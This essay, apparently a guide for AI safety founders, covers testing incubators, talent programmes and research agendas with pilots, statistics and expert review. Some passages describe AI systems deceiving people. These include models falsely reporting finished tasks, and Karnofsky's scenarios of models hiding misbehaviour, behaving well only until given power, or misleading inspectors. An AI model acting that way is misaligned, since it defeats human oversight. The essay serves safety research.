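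Paying customers can also lead an organisation away from its purpose. Petersson writes impact as magnitude times direction, which is close to adoption times effectiveness, and thinks some people neglect magnitude because they are so worried about direction. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) was worried about direction. He expected that young people encouraged to start an "AI safety" organisation would by default end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to big AI companies. Such a company could pass every test above, but he guessed that this would make things worse.

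### Refine: none out of five

Some ideas can't be tested with a memo or a script. To find out whether an incubator produces good researchers or organisations, founders have to run one, and they usually compromise by running a pilot.

Adam Shimi ran a small first programme, Refine, at the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. He assumed that alignment needed many more researchers with radically different agendas, and that the available mentors were steering newcomers towards the few existing ones. Refine took five people for three months, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people could know things about alignment, then ten weeks writing up ideas and getting feedback. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor so that he wouldn't pull them towards an agenda of his own. Five established researchers agreed beforehand to judge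 the work of at least a few participants. Conjecture announced that it would try to replicate and scale the programme if it succeeded in "producing exciting new research and researchers", but didn't specify how much would be enough.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five. Yet in the leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, so judging by the survey alone, he would have given the pilot a perfect score. The participants had also published about 25 posts between them on the Alignment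 Forum.

He blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised only on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, the communities that popularised AI safety, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He hadn't selected strictly enough for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone. He also thought the programme should have spent its early weeks showing participants the flaws in their understanding of the problem.

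All of that could justify a second, better cohort, but Shimi decided against one. A proper attempt would take more effort, and other programmes had grown. He had also come to doubt the programme's aim. Training people to look for new directions, he wrote, leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he had a plan for working on that question himself. So Refine ended mainly because he doubted its assumption about effectiveness, that the field most needed new agendas. He could have questioned that assumption before recruiting anybody, although running the programme may have led him to question it.

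### A year of incubating longtermists

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project assumed that too few people were founding organisations to improve the long-term future, and that this might not change without an incubator. From April 2020 to May 2021, its team of one to three people spent about $300,000, most of it from Open Philanthropy, on a series of small trials.

It began with a survey. More than 250 people identified themselves as actual or possible founders, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In the autumn the team ran a part-time fellowship for ten people, who spent ten weeks looking for ideas and testing them. It cost about $80,000 and took 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. The fellows ended up in seven groups, which could seek up to $100,000 each from a panel of funders:

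- Five of the seven groups applied.
- Three received offers, of $53,000, $30,000 and $16,000. The smallest was for a change of career instead of the venture the person had pitched.
- One accepted, a fellow who wanted to research practical ways of improving productivity and protecting lives, such as cleaner air.

Forty interviews in early 2021 confirmed the survey's main result, that the people the team most wanted to work with were too rare to build a programme around.

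The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project concluded that the fellowship had validated its basic hypotheses but fallen short of its intended outcomes. These conclusions are consistent because the hypotheses were about whether people would take part, find the time and make progress on their ideas. The fellows' average rating was 8, but the funders were less impressed and didn't fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone. The staff admitted afterwards that their enthusiasm had given them blind spots and that they hadn't fully challenged the fellows on the limits of their expertise.

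The three founders closed the project mainly because one had taken another job, one was going to graduate school and the third didn't want to continue alone. They said some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising, but they still disagreed about how promising it was. They hadn't set a rule for when to stop, so although all three were well informed, they could each draw a different conclusion from the same pilots.

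An1lam, who commented on the organisers' account, thought the project hadn't been entrepreneurial enough. An1lam argued that it had treated the shortage of experienced founders as an obstacle, when an incubator exists to produce them, and that several successful organisations in effective altruism were started by first-time founders. The organisers replied that they had been looking for people who were ready to start immediately, and that few longtermist ideas suit the method of finding a product that sells and then expanding. Another contributor noted that the founders of Dropbox could become experts on their subject just by working on it, which is harder in AI safety or biosecurity. The project's ten fellows were too few to settle the disagreement. Comparing a cohort of promising beginners with a cohort of experienced founders might have settled it, but would have required far more people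 than the project could find.

### Catalyze's eleven organisations

When Catalyze Impact started in 2023, its founders assumed that AI safety had more talented researchers than open positions, and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ them. They therefore wanted to help people found new organisations, and asked for $635,000 to run a three-month programme for up to 20 participants, with two months in London.

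They also wrote down what would count as success. At least 30 per cent of the new organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. At least 60 per cent of participants would find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with them four months after it ended. The new organisations would also do good research, for example by presenting at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years.

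Kidd, who co-directs the research fellowship MATS, gave Catalyze a small grant and advised it to run a cheap version of its programme first, because there might not be enough strong founders. Catalyze coached people who were starting organisations, spent a week designing a product with a new group that evaluates AI models, and held a dinner for about 25 potential founders. By mid-2024 it had about 130 expressions of interest and $130,000, half of what it had said would be enough for a reduced programme. It went ahead with an adjusted programme.

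The programme was sensibly designed so that a bad match could end before anyone paid for a flight. Catalyze Impact told applicants they would spend November and December 2024 online, trying out possible co-founders on joint projects. Each pair would then decide whether to continue, and the staff would decide whether to bring them to London in January.

Eleven organisations took part, and Catalyze Impact published their plans and the funding they wanted. The last column gives later news from Catalyze's 2025 donor report and Kidd's essay of late 2025. A dash means that neither source mentions the organisation.

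| Organisation | Plan | Funding sought | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards against AI agents that try to evade them | $400,000 | $15,000 in donations |
| Unnamed "stealth" company | Automate alignment research | $400,000 | Founder joined Lyra's to start Coordinal Research |
| Lyra Research | Automate safety research | $100,000 | Coordinal raised $110,000 |
| TamperSec | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Venture-backed by late 2025 |
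| Luthien | Make methods of controlling untrusted AI usable in products | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | $264,000 | Seed funding for a communications project |
| Netholabs | Record and model mouse brains | Investors, no sum given | – |
| More Light | Protect insiders who speak out | About $700,000 | – |
| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | $100,000–500,000 | – |
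| Anchor Research | Test AI agents over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | – |
| Aintelope | Alignment mechanisms from biology | 475,000 | – |

This thin record dates from 2025, when most of the money raised would not yet have run out, so it can't show which of the eleven were still working in late 2026. It does show that founders changed their plans quickly. Two of them merged within months, and a third pair had moved from fellowships to communications. The discussion of closures covers the merged organisation's later history.

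Catalyze called the pilot successful and invited people to register for future rounds. Participants estimated that the programme had accelerated them by about 11 months on average. By the end of the London phase, 85 per cent rated their time as at least three times as valuable as what they would have done instead. These are good results, but Catalyze had promised results on other measures. The largest sum in its report was far below $1 million, though the year wasn't over. The eleven organisations listed 16 founders, of whom nine, just under three in five, were in teams. Mehta of Lyra credited the programme's co-founder matching, but some of the other teams may have formed before it. Although the theory of change began with a shortage of jobs, Catalyze didn't report how many jobs the new organisations had created.

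Another difficulty is that TamperSec, perhaps the most successful of them, might well have succeeded without Catalyze, though Catalyze may have helped it a lot. Its founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the programme began, and had three other backers.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Training programmes usually test their theory of change by asking the participants. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, surveyed its early alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The same percentage said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS.

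Even the first figure is uncertain, because about 85 alumni didn't reply. The true figure could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if all of them had left the field, to 90 per cent, if none had. Estimates of what would have happened without the programme are also uncertain, because participants must imagine the career they would have had. They may overstate the programme's effect out of gratitude, or understate it to credit their own talent. "Possibly" is also an easy answer to give, so pooling it with "probably" makes the result look stronger.

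By the time it recruited for summer 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reports that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. These figures do not show how much MATS helped its fellows, because such a selective programme would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

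In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add something to the field, but a better résumé may only help its owner get a position that somebody else would have filled. An internal analysis of the survey treats its results as an upper bound on impact, because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

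A better method is to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published this comparison or any other, and that none had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. She suggests that programmes use the application scores they already hold and check public profiles to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. For past applicants, a programme needs fresh consent or another documented legal basis for using their data. A new programme can ask for consent with a tick-box on its application form.

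In an invented example, a programme costs $3 million and 48 of its 60 participants work in AI safety 18 months later, which comes to $62,500 for each of the 48. If 60 per cent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also work in the field by then, the programme accounts for only about 12 of the 48. If half of those 12 took jobs that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled, the programme has added six people to the field, at $500,000 each.

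The near-miss comparison can provide the second of those numbers but not the third. To get the third, Thomas-Walters would ask hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied.

The comparison can also be biased in either direction. If the selectors can tell who is better, the people just above the line will do better for that reason alone, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. If rejection discourages applicants, that also inflates the estimate. But rejected applicants often join another programme, and then the comparison only measures how much better this programme is than the next best one. A funder may want that number, but it understates what training does for people who would otherwise get none.

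The first of these biases may be small. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who was admitted, but not their mentors' ratings. These figures cover only people who were good enough to be admitted, so they don't show that selection is useless. They do suggest that selection is close to arbitrary near the admission cutoff, as the comparison requires.

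A more serious objection is that the comparison measures the wrong people. A worker at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said that it runs a course of 15 mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. None of the near-misses resembles those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They may enter the field either way, but with help they might enter it a year sooner, or found something they otherwise wouldn't have. MATS has testimony of such effects. One respondent said that the evaluation group Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and another thought that the research agenda behind Timaeus would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

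Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to bring people into the field faster, and that an updated impact analysis was under way. When another commenter proposed choosing some fellows by lottery, he objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick the best candidates, and that waiting 6 to 18 months for results would lose valuable time if powerful AI is close. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

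### What a small pilot can rule out

Near-miss comparisons need more people than most pilots have. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 further applicants on a waiting list. Suppose it compared those 63, leaving out any who were later admitted, with the 63 weakest applicants it accepted, and suppose about half of each group would normally enter the field. The programme's effect would have to be about 25 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 12 people on each side, the effect would have to be nearly 60 points, so small programmes would have to pool their data.

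A pilot with no successes is also weaker evidence against a programme than it seems. If the programme's true success rate were 26 per cent, a pilot with ten participants would still have no successes about 5 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, no successes among ten participants is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 26 per cent. The table gives this upper limit for other sizes of pilot. Its last column gives the chance that a pilot includes no exceptional participants, assuming that one in 50 is exceptional.

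| Participants | Highest success rate compatible with no successes | Chance of no one-in-50 participant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 50 | 6% | 36% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% |

If those exceptional people produce most of the value, an average from a small pilot is nearly worthless. Suppose an ordinary participant is worth 1 and one in 50 is worth 100, so that the true average is about 3. A pilot of 20 people will probably include no exceptional participant, and its average will be 1. If it includes one, the average will be about 6. No pilot of that size can produce an average close to 3. A founder whose pilot averages 6 will also find it very hard to believe that the result was luck.

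Small pilots are much better at refuting predictions of a high success rate than of a low one. If Shimi had predicted that three in five participants would develop radically new agendas, the chance of seeing none would have been 1 per cent, and he could have dropped the theory if that happened. If he had predicted one in ten, still a remarkable rate for something so rare, the chance of seeing none would have been 59 per cent. Founders should therefore write down the rate they expect before the pilot starts. If it is low, they should test an earlier step that most participants ought to pass, such as finding a co-founder or persuading a sceptical researcher that the idea is new.

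## Technical experiments that can rule out a research agenda

To test its agenda, a research group has to find a narrow claim that must be true for the agenda to succeed and that a few weeks or months of work could show to be false. No experiment can refute the broad claim that "this line of work will make AI safer", because the work could always succeed later despite a disappointing result. A trial with users can show that a safety team would install a tool, but not that the research behind it is sound.

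### Writing a claim that can fail

The group with a training method against deception might write:

> On a model we can download, our training will at least halve the rate at which the model falsely reports that it has finished a task, including on kinds of task we left out of training. Our training will also reduce that rate more than a one-line instruction to be honest does.

The group measures false reports because it can count them, whereas two people may disagree about whether something is deception. It includes the left-out tasks because a model can learn to behave well only in situations it recognises. The one-line instruction is a baseline, the simplest alternative anyone would try. If it works as well as a method that took months of research, the method has no use on this task.

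The experiment also needs enough tasks to detect an improvement. If the model now gives false reports on 20 per cent of tasks, the group needs about 200 tasks with the method and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 10 per cent. With 30 of each, the chance is only about one in five, so failing to detect a fall would be very weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

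The group should check that its experiment can detect success before trusting a failure. Biologists call this check a positive control. The group could train a second copy of the model directly on the test tasks, which would be cheating in a real test but should certainly reduce the false reports. If the measurement still shows no improvement, the measurement is broken.

The hardest part of designing these experiments is choosing a claim that matters. Researchers can easily test something that would be true whether or not their agenda was any good, such as that their method runs on a larger model. If they would carry on after either result, the test won't help them decide whether to continue.

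### Ought: can people solve a problem in pieces?

Ought, a non-profit lab, studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem together when each of them sees only a small part of it. If this worked, people could supervise an AI system on problems too large for any one person to follow, by checking one small step at a time. Ought could test the idea on people, without waiting for better AI.

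One approach was the relay, in which each person works on a problem for a short time and leaves notes for a successor who has seen nothing else. Ought tried this with programming. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a relay with mathematics problems, and somebody who watched it later wrote that it hadn't been particularly informative. The groups struggled, but the cause could have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software. It would have helped to have a positive control, in which one person with plenty of time tried the same problem with the same software. If that person couldn't solve it either, the relay format wasn't the cause of the failure.

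Ought (2020) ran a better-controlled test on arguments. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a cut-off, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

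The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. Ought also checked that people couldn't guess the answers. Participants who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50 per cent, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

With the most favourable settings, judges who saw the steps separately let through ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. But Ought picked those settings after seeing the data, and other settings did much worse:

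| Estimate used for each step | Cut-off | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

An accuracy of 59 per cent is 29 right out of 49, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Ought called the method brittle and said the results didn't show whether arguments with subclaims did better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim (69 against 65 per cent accuracy at their best settings). That comparison tested the agenda more directly than the overall accuracy did, because factored cognition depends on further division being helpful.

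Some of the errors came from the experiment's design. In one example, an expert falsely claimed that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban. Ebert was glad the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation could show that something was missing from the text. Ought proposed letting experts rebut claims in their own words.

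Larger arguments also give judges more chances to reject a true claim, which passed only if they approved every step. The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. If each step had the same, independent chance of approval, a pass rate of 42 per cent would mean that judges approved about 81 per cent of the steps. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep, which would have about 150 steps at the same rate of branching. Judges would then have to approve 99.5 per cent of the steps for even half of the true claims to pass. Each step could be easier in a larger argument, and a better rule could tolerate some errors, but a group can make this kind of estimate before recruiting anyone.

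Ought could have made its test much harder to explain away by choosing the settings on 25 arguments and then predicting that those settings would classify at least 18 of the other 24 correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about 1 per cent of the time. A method that was really 80 per cent accurate would pass 81 per cent of the time, and one that was 69 per cent accurate would pass only about a third of the time.

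Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which first helped forecasters build and track their predictions and later became an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Elicit largely continued Ought's earlier agenda. In *My notes for managees at Ought*, co-founder Stuhlmueller describes it as a bet on decomposition, which tests whether a large task, such as answering a question from the literature, can be split into subtasks that people understand.

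Elicit could show that language models make decomposition practical, which a few hundred paid judges never could. But a popular product is weak evidence for the safety claim, since researchers will use whatever saves them time. The key condition, according to stuhlmueller, is that decomposition must scale as well as training a system end to end, on final answers alone. To test that, someone would have to build both versions, give them the same questions, and compare their answers as the questions get harder.

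### Comparing with something simpler

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders, which it had been working on, with a simpler method called probes on a practical task. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-describe the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. Probes are classifiers that researchers train directly on the model's internal activity to detect one particular thing.

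Lewis Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority after negative results on downstream tasks. They report this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a post that Arb Research lists among DeepMind's work for the year.

The baseline was so important because a method can look successful until it is compared with a simpler one. Suppose a team uses an autoencoder to catch requests from people planning harm, and it catches 80 in every 100. Without that comparison, the team could publish the result and hire two more people. If a probe that took an afternoon to build catches 90 with no more false alarms, the autoencoder is worse for the job. Interpretability is particularly vulnerable to this mistake because a feature that seems to mean "deception" is fascinating to look at even if nobody can use it.

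The comparison doesn't rule out every use of sparse autoencoders. To train a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for and have examples of it. An autoencoder might still help them notice something they hadn't thought of, and a test of detection provides little evidence about that. Giving the method lower priority therefore seems more proportionate than abandoning it. The lab also continued with interpretability, and the same list includes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Neel Nanda and colleagues.

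DeepMind's researchers had other projects to move to and kept their salaries. A start-up whose name, funding and staff all depended on sparse autoencoders would have found the same result much harder to accept. Founders can reduce this difficulty by defining the organisation by the problem it works on rather than its method.

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit lab, tried to train a classifier that would never let through text describing an injury. It later corrected its first report on the project. A single failure can refute the claim that a classifier never fails, but no amount of testing can confirm it. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen texts, its true failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or a thousand failures in a million texts. Random samples also don't show how well it would perform against someone deliberately choosing texts to get past it.

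A single failure disproves the claim that failures never happen after the training, but it doesn't show whether the training made them rarer, and a reduction may be all the agenda needs. A group that aims for zero failures should therefore also write a comparative claim, for instance that a motivated person will take at least four times as long to find a failure after the training as before it.

### Timaeus: success on a question about understanding

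Timaeus, a research group, began with a plan to test its own agenda. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. The assumption was that structure forms in phase transitions, relatively sudden changes that researchers could detect with tools from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such models learn. If structure forms gradually, without detectable transitions, there is much less for the method to find.

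The team asked donors on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, for money to assess the agenda over six months. It would look for transitions in a toy model that others had already studied, then in small language models as they learned to continue a repeated pattern. It would then try several other models with known internal structure and check whether the transitions matched that structure. These were good choices because the team could compare its results with an independent answer.

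The team didn't specify in its proposal what result would count as failure. It wrote that in six months it expected "to have gathered enough evidence to confirm" that the research programme was viable. It could have written instead that it would have serious doubts about the programme if its measures missed the formation of known structure in three of the first five models, or if they found nothing that an ordinary plot of the model's error didn't already show.

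Donors gave the project about $145,000, and the results were encouraging. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) presented a paper which found that language models acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, in discrete, interpretable stages. Hoogland called the project "a major success" and said its main predictions had held up in several settings. One planned analysis, sorting a model's weights by their role in each transition, was still unfinished.

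That was reasonable support for a claim about how networks learn. The safety claim depended on further steps, which Hoogland acknowledged by saying that the next priority was to "make direct contact with alignment". In a later comment, Hoogland agreed that the existing theory covered only how models handle new examples of the kind they were trained on. Timaeus was working on unfamiliar situations, which are the important ones for safety, but had not yet published anything on them.

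By November 2024, when Hoogland gave the interview in AXRP's *38.2* (2024), Timaeus was trying to scale its tools to the largest models as quickly as possible. It had also asked for $670,000 for four applied projects. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* describes the final aim as tests that judge a model by understanding it, not only by its behaviour. The group received $80,680 through Manifund for this. In August 2026 Hoogland closed the grant with an unusually candid list of what had happened:

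- The work on such tests fed into another paper, but Timaeus never published the project itself, partly because others had taken up its main ideas.
- Timaeus didn't build its detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), though somebody else succeeded with a closely related technique.
- The project on whether training favours simple but deceptive solutions became a position paper, and the applied work continues.
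- Timaeus didn't do the project on jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, though it studied related questions.

None of this refutes developmental interpretability, because research plans change and the group received only an eighth of the money it had asked donors for, though it had other funders. It also doesn't confirm that the method can make a model safer. Three years after the first proposal, the evidence for that was still much weaker than the evidence that the method can explain training, and nobody had set a result in advance that would require them to ask whether the evidence was good enough.

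### A portfolio in which every bet could fail

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute launched a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Sequent described its plan as a portfolio of bets on theory and experiment, "all of which could fail". Any one of them, if it succeeded, would give more confidence that a superintelligent system was safe before anybody trained it. Sequent planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Two weeks later, it changed its name to Resolution (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

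Researchers with a portfolio of bets can more easily admit that one has failed, because they can move to another without closing the organisation. Resolution seems to take this seriously, as its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists finding evidence of why alignment is hard among its aims, alongside making progress on it. A job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* asks for someone who can help sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". Sequent also said that one reason to stay outside the AI companies is that it might need "to yell", since an independent group can be louder if it finds only obstacles.

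The portfolio as a whole is still hard to refute. If each of five independent bets has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed 41 per cent of the time. All five will fail the other 59 per cent of the time, so their failure would be only weak evidence that the founders had misjudged the odds. The bets may also share an assumption, such as that theory can yield useful insights about real neural networks. If that assumption has an even chance of being true, and each bet has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if it is true and none if it is false, the chance of at least one success falls to 34 per cent.

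Each bet therefore needs its own result that would count as failure. Resolution will receive $52 million of its $160 million only if it meets conditions on hiring and the need for computing power, not on research results. That may be sensible for a funder who doesn't want researchers to chase a milestone, but it leaves the research directors, who have a lot of autonomy, to decide when to stop working on a bet.

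Some research agendas may not be testable within months. The announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and says this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Experiments can't do much to test a project like that, so its founders have to rely on argument and on whether other theorists find the intermediate results useful.

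### What a negative result shows

When an experiment fails, the agenda may be wrong, but the experiment may also have been too small, or the models too weak to show the effect. Founders will naturally prefer an explanation that lets them continue.

How much founders should change their minds after a failed experiment depends on how likely it was to succeed if the agenda was right. Suppose they think the agenda has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the experiment would succeed by luck 5 per cent of the time if it was wrong. If the experiment would succeed 80 per cent of the time with a right agenda, a failure lowers that chance from 50 to 17 per cent. If it would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, because the experiment is small or the model is weak, a failure lowers the chance only to 42 per cent. Most groups would carry on at 42 per cent, and they might be right to, but they would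 have learned almost nothing from three months of work.

Ought's relay experiment was attractive because success would have been impressive, but its failure couldn't rule much out. Nobody would expect a handful of people with ten minutes each to solve a hard textbook problem, even if factored cognition works well with thousands of small contributions.

The suspicion that a model is too weak is easier to test than it sounds. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried factored cognition on GPT-3, an early large language model, with arithmetic problems nested inside one another:

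| Levels of nesting | Correct when solved step by step | Correct when answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

The advantage of working in steps over answering directly grew from about four times to more than ten times as the problems got harder, which the 17 per cent alone doesn't show. One wrong step ruins the final answer, and GPT-3 made many wrong steps. A stronger model might make fewer. It might also answer directly so well that nobody needs the steps, which would be bad for the agenda for a different reason. Running the same test on a series of models, from weak to strong, shows which of these is happening.

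Founders can excuse any failed experiment by saying that the models aren't good enough yet, so they should specify beforehand how good a model needs to be. For example, they might write that the method should work on any model that solves 90 per cent of the individual steps. They can then work on something else until such a model is released, and test the method on it.

### Why good results can mislead

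Successful experiments can also be misleading. Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why an AI system could pass its tests and still be dangerous. He contrasts this with car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash.

The Lance Armstrong problem is that a seemingly well-behaved system may only be good at hiding its misbehaviour, as the cyclist was for years. If a group testing a method against deception sees fewer false reports, the method may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught the model to lie better or to lie only when nobody is likely to check. Karnofsky points out that this last result could still be useful if people check often.

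In the King Lear problem, the system really is well behaved while people are in control, as Lear's elder daughters appeared to be until he gave them his kingdom. Nobody can run a clean test of what AI systems will do once they have the chance to take power, because giving them that chance would no longer be a test. Sequent is trying to address roughly this gap by looking for principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled situations will carry over to situations nobody can control.

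The lab mice problem is that today's systems may lack the abilities that would make future ones dangerous, so studying them is like studying human medicine on mice. This part of Karnofsky's account has aged the most. When he wrote it, it wasn't clear that researchers could train an AI system to deceive its supervisors even if they tried, and he wanted more work on building examples. Arb Research now lists an Anthropic paper that tests lie detection methods on a suite of dishonest models, although a model deliberately made dishonest may differ from one that became dishonest on its own.

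Finally, the first contact problem concerns systems far more capable than people. They might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or rearrange their own internals to mislead anyone who inspects them. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, describes a similar worry in an interview presented by Reed (2026), where he says he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

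An experiment can give a founder good reason to stop if it fails, even when success would offer little reassurance. If a lie detector fails on models that lie clumsily, its makers need a strong argument for why it would work on skilled liars. If it succeeds, it is worth testing on better liars. The makers can make each test a little harder to fool by making it look like ordinary use, or by having another team train the dishonest models without saying how. These changes don't solve the King Lear problem, which is that a model may behave well while people have power over it and differently once they don't.

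### Letting agents run the experiments

By 2026 a small group could hand much of the engineering to research agents, AI systems that write code, run experiments and analyse the results with little supervision. Sequent dates this to late 2025, when rapid improvements in coding agents made automated experiments feasible. Agents are well suited to the dull parts of a good test that founders used to skip because they took weeks, such as building a simple baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds, or trying the method on six models instead of one.

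Agents are worse at judging whether an experiment answers the question. Researchers learn through long experience and close mentoring which experiments are worth running. Sequent is investing heavily in automation, but accepts that models can't yet judge this as well as the best people. It also expects some of the models' mistakes to be very hard to catch, and isn't confident that automated research will work in time.

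A founder who has an AI agent run an experiment should still decide which claim to test, which baseline to use and what result would count as failure, since these decisions make the test worth running. The founder should also read a sample of the raw outputs, not only the agent's summary, and can plant an error in the data to see whether the agent reports it.

When experiments are easy to run, the problem of Ought's settings returns on a larger scale. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a useless method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look good, and the agent will probably put that one at the top of its report. The remedy is to set some data aside, let the agent experiment freely on the rest, and then test only the winning version on the unseen data. Sequent hopes that theory will help catch the remaining false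 results, because each would have to pass an experiment and also withstand an attempt to explain why it should be true.

Faster prototyping doesn't necessarily change what to test first. If AI agents cut the time needed for the non-profit's prototype from twelve weeks to two, the number of weeks divided by the chance of ending the project falls from 30 to 5. The same ratio for the week of interviews with developers is only 1.7, so the founders should still do the interviews first.

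## Asking experts for criticism

The non-profit's founders can use interviews and a prototype to find out whether developers will use their test for dangerous capabilities. But these methods can't show whether delaying a release makes a catastrophe less likely or just means the same model comes out three months later. The founders can support that step only by argument, and the people most likely to find a flaw in their argument have usually spent years on the subject. Most of these experts are also busy and polite, and many learnt what they know from one another.

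### What to send and what to ask

A short written plan gets more useful criticism from an expert than a call does. Founders usually consult an expert on a call, where they describe the idea with some enthusiasm and ask "What do you think?" This mostly produces encouragement, which tells them little if the reviewer approves nearly everything. One or two pages are enough to set out the steps from activities to result, the evidence for each step, and the two or three riskiest assumptions, marked so that the reviewer spends her time on them. The founders should leave out their own probabilities, because a reviewer who sees "40 per cent" will tend to give a similar figure.

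The non-profit could send these questions with its plan:

> 1. What is the strongest reason this plan will fail?
> 2. What is the chance that, within three years, a developer changes a release decision because of our test?
> 3. What is the chance that each marked assumption is true, if the steps before it hold?
> 4. Suppose developers use the test for years and the risk is no lower. What is the most likely explanation?
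> 5. How could this plan make things worse?
> 6. Which of your answers rest on something you have seen or worked out yourself, and which on what other people think?
> 7. What could we find out in the next month that would change your mind?
> 8. Who would disagree with you?

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, put similar questions to 17 people in the field. He asked which activity would reduce the risk most, what its theory of change was and whether it could backfire. He asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others.

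Asking reviewers for the strongest reason a plan might fail lets them criticise it without seeming rude. But every reviewer will then produce an objection, even to an excellent plan, so eight objections from eight reviewers are no evidence against it. Founders can also ask each reviewer for the probability that the plan will succeed, which shows how seriously she takes her own objection. If she describes a devastating flaw but gives the plan a 60 per cent chance, she doesn't think the flaw is likely to sink it.

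The founders should collect each expert's answers separately, before any discussion. In a meeting, experts may adjust their views after the most respected person speaks, and the founders then cannot tell which opinions are independent.

*The Economics of Advice* (Sariri, 2025) studies a programme that collects advice in roughly this order. At Creative Destruction Lab, technology start-ups meet every eight weeks with investors who mentor them. A week before each meeting, the mentors receive a dossier on each start-up's goals and prepare their feedback. On the morning of the meeting, the founders see four to six mentors in private, and in the afternoon the whole group debates the goals. The data covered 192 mentors and 253 start-ups. Founders mostly wanted to carry out their ideas and acquire resources, while mentors typically advised them to "do less and learn more".

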